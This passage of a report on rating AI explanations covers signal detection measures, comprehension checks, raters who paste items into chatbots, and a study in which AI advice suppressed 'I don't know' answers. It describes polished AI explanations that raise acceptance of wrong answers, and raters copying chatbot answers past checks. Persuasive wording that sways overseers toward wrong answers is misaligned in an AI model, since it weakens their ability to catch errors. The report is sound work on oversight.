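| **c** | −0.29 | −0.69 | −0.31 |

If polish mostly persuades, raters find the explanations easier to read and accept 73% of all answers instead of 60%, but they understand no more than before, and their verdicts are right 65% of the time instead of 70%. A developer who saw only the ease ratings and the acceptance rate might be pleased. Most of the change is in c, which means that polish has made raters readier to accept both correct and incorrect answers.

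If polish helps raters understand an explanation, comprehension rises along with ease. Raters accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so d′ (how well they tell right answers from wrong ones) goes up while c (their overall bias toward accepting or rejecting) hardly changes. Ease rises by the same amount whether or not comprehension does, so ease alone can't distinguish the two cases.

Comprehension scores could also rise while d′ stayed the same, which would suggest that raters followed the arguments better but were no better at spotting the false ones. Or d′ could rise without any change in comprehension scores, perhaps because clear writing left raters more time to check the arithmetic, or because the inference questions didn't measure what had improved.

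With 400 judgements of each kind of explanation, the team could easily detect the change in c. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its change from −0.29 to −0.69 would run from about −0.53 to −0.26. The interval for the change in d′ from 1.10 to 0.97 would run from −0.40 to 0.15, so the team couldn't be sure that discrimination had fallen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, they would need more than 4,000 judgements of each kind, though 400 would be enough to show the rise in d′ to 1.55 clearly.

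### Understanding a false argument

A rater can understand the wrong rationale well enough to pass a comprehension check and still accept it. A rater who answers that the tank would hold 100 litres after two rounds knows what the argument implies, but the answer doesn't show whether the rater believes the argument or has tested it.

The team should therefore look at verdicts and comprehension together. Suppose that 30% of the raters who passed the check accepted a wrong answer in plain wording and 40% did in polished wording, while the figures for those who failed were 55% and 85%. These also average to the 40% and 58% in the table, since 60% of raters passed. Polish would then have raised acceptance by 10 points among raters who understood the argument and 30 points among those who didn't, so better comprehension would be a promising remedy. It would be less promising if acceptance had risen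 by 18 points in both groups, because understanding the argument wouldn't have made raters any less easily swayed by polish.

This comparison provides weaker evidence than the main one. The team can randomize wording but not comprehension, so raters who pass may also be more careful or better at arithmetic. Polish could also change which raters pass, even if the pass rate stays at 60%.

### Checks that change the rater

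Measuring comprehension can alter it. *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 175 experiments, found that people remembered something better when they had to predict how well they would remember it, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The effect was larger for related pairs of words (0.44) and slightly negative for unrelated ones (−0.09).

Simple ratings seem less likely to affect how well people understand a text. In Hausman and Kubik (2023), *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, 210 people read a text in five sections, and some later judged how well they had understood it. The judgements didn't improve comprehension a week later, even when people had first been told to recall the text silently. So asking raters how easy an explanation was to read probably does little harm.

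Inference questions and planted errors are more intrusive, because they tell raters what to look for. Winograd and Johnston found that several children mentioned the absurd sentence only when asked whether any sentences didn't fit. In the crossed experiment, raters would know after the first few problems that questions were coming, and might read more carefully. A second group of raters should therefore give only verdicts. If their verdicts differ from the first group's, the checks have changed what the team wanted to measure.

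If an occasional question makes raters more careful, that may be welcome in everyday oversight. The results, however, describe raters who expect to be tested.

Checks also take time and money. Felder and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour and cost €15 per person for three traces. At that rate, the 1,600 judgements in the crossed experiment would take over 500 hours and cost about €8,000. Checks on short explanations should be much cheaper, since those sessions also included training and an interview. In routine rating, a developer could check comprehension on one explanation in twenty, after the rater's verdict, so that raters wouldn't know in advance which explanations would be checked.

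Cheating is a harder problem. A rater can paste an explanation and a question into a chatbot and copy the answer, and current models could pass all the checks described here. Some people break the rules even when little is at stake. Of the 241 people who finished Hausman and Kubik's study, 31 admitted to taking notes, looking things up or being too distracted to make much effort. Participants had been promised that admitting this wouldn't affect their pay, but raters who have to pass a check wouldn't get that promise.

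Felder and colleagues held their sessions one to one by video and recorded participants' screens, which makes copying harder but also explains some of the cost. A cheaper precaution is to invite a few raters each week to explain one of their recent verdicts aloud. If a rater has been using a chatbot for the verdicts too, the developer is getting an AI system's opinion instead of the human one it paid for.

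### Letting raters say they didn't follow

Rating forms usually collect a verdict whether or not the rater has understood the explanation. An option such as "I couldn't follow this" could help, but people may not use it much when an AI has just given them an answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

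The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer when no money depended on it.

| | No AI | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Live advice on request (314 people)** | 36% | 6% |
| **Prepared advice on request (310)** | 44% | 3% |
| **Same, with confidence ratings (812)** | 17% | 1% |
| **Same, without confidence ratings (843)** | 32% | 2% |
| **Advice shown automatically (853)** | 35% | 1% |

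In the last three experiments combined, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. (Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking about confidence encouraged people to guess, which would explain why so few declined in that experiment even without AI.)

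Other participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. These incentives made people with AI more accurate. In two of the three experiments, they also made people with AI decline more often, but never more than 8% of the time. When the advice appeared automatically, people declined 7% of the questions, got 14% right and got 79% wrong. They lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, though they could have avoided any loss by declining every question. People without AI lost an average of 0.7 cents per question.

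Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly relying on a good tool, because the AI's advice was bad. Relying on it did produce bad results, but participants may still have had sensible reasons for doing so. They didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to defeat the model, and someone who expects an AI to be right most of the time has good reason to repeat its answer. Some newer models often got all but the hardest question right. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently with reliable advice.

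The experiments also don't show that fluent wording caused the effect, since nobody saw the same advice in clumsy wording. Having any answer to give may be enough to cause it. And the participants were answering questions, not judging explanations. Still, a rater is in much the same position as the people who saw advice automatically, because an answer is already on the screen and nothing requires the rater to admit confusion.

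This is a reason to offer the option on every item as a button that raters can't overlook. A button also makes the responses easy to count. Marcoccia and colleagues had to classify written answers by hand, and they gave up on using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to confirm the results because both were unreliable at it.

Payment should make the option worth choosing. If a rater gains *g* for a right verdict, loses *l* for a wrong one and gets nothing for "I couldn't follow this", giving a verdict pays only when the chance of being right is above

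l/(g + l)

With equal gains and losses, the threshold is 50%. That suits open questions about films, where a guess is usually wrong. But a rater who has to accept or reject an answer can expect to be right at least half the time by choosing whichever verdict seems more likely, so equal stakes give no reason to admit confusion. If the loss for a wrong verdict is three times the gain for a right one, the threshold is 75%. A developer can apply such a rule only to test items with known answers, mixed in with the rest.

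The "I couldn't follow this" button misses raters who wrongly think they followed, so it can supplement comprehension checks but not replace them. If polished wording halved the number of button presses while comprehension stayed at 60%, raters would be just as confused but less likely to report it.
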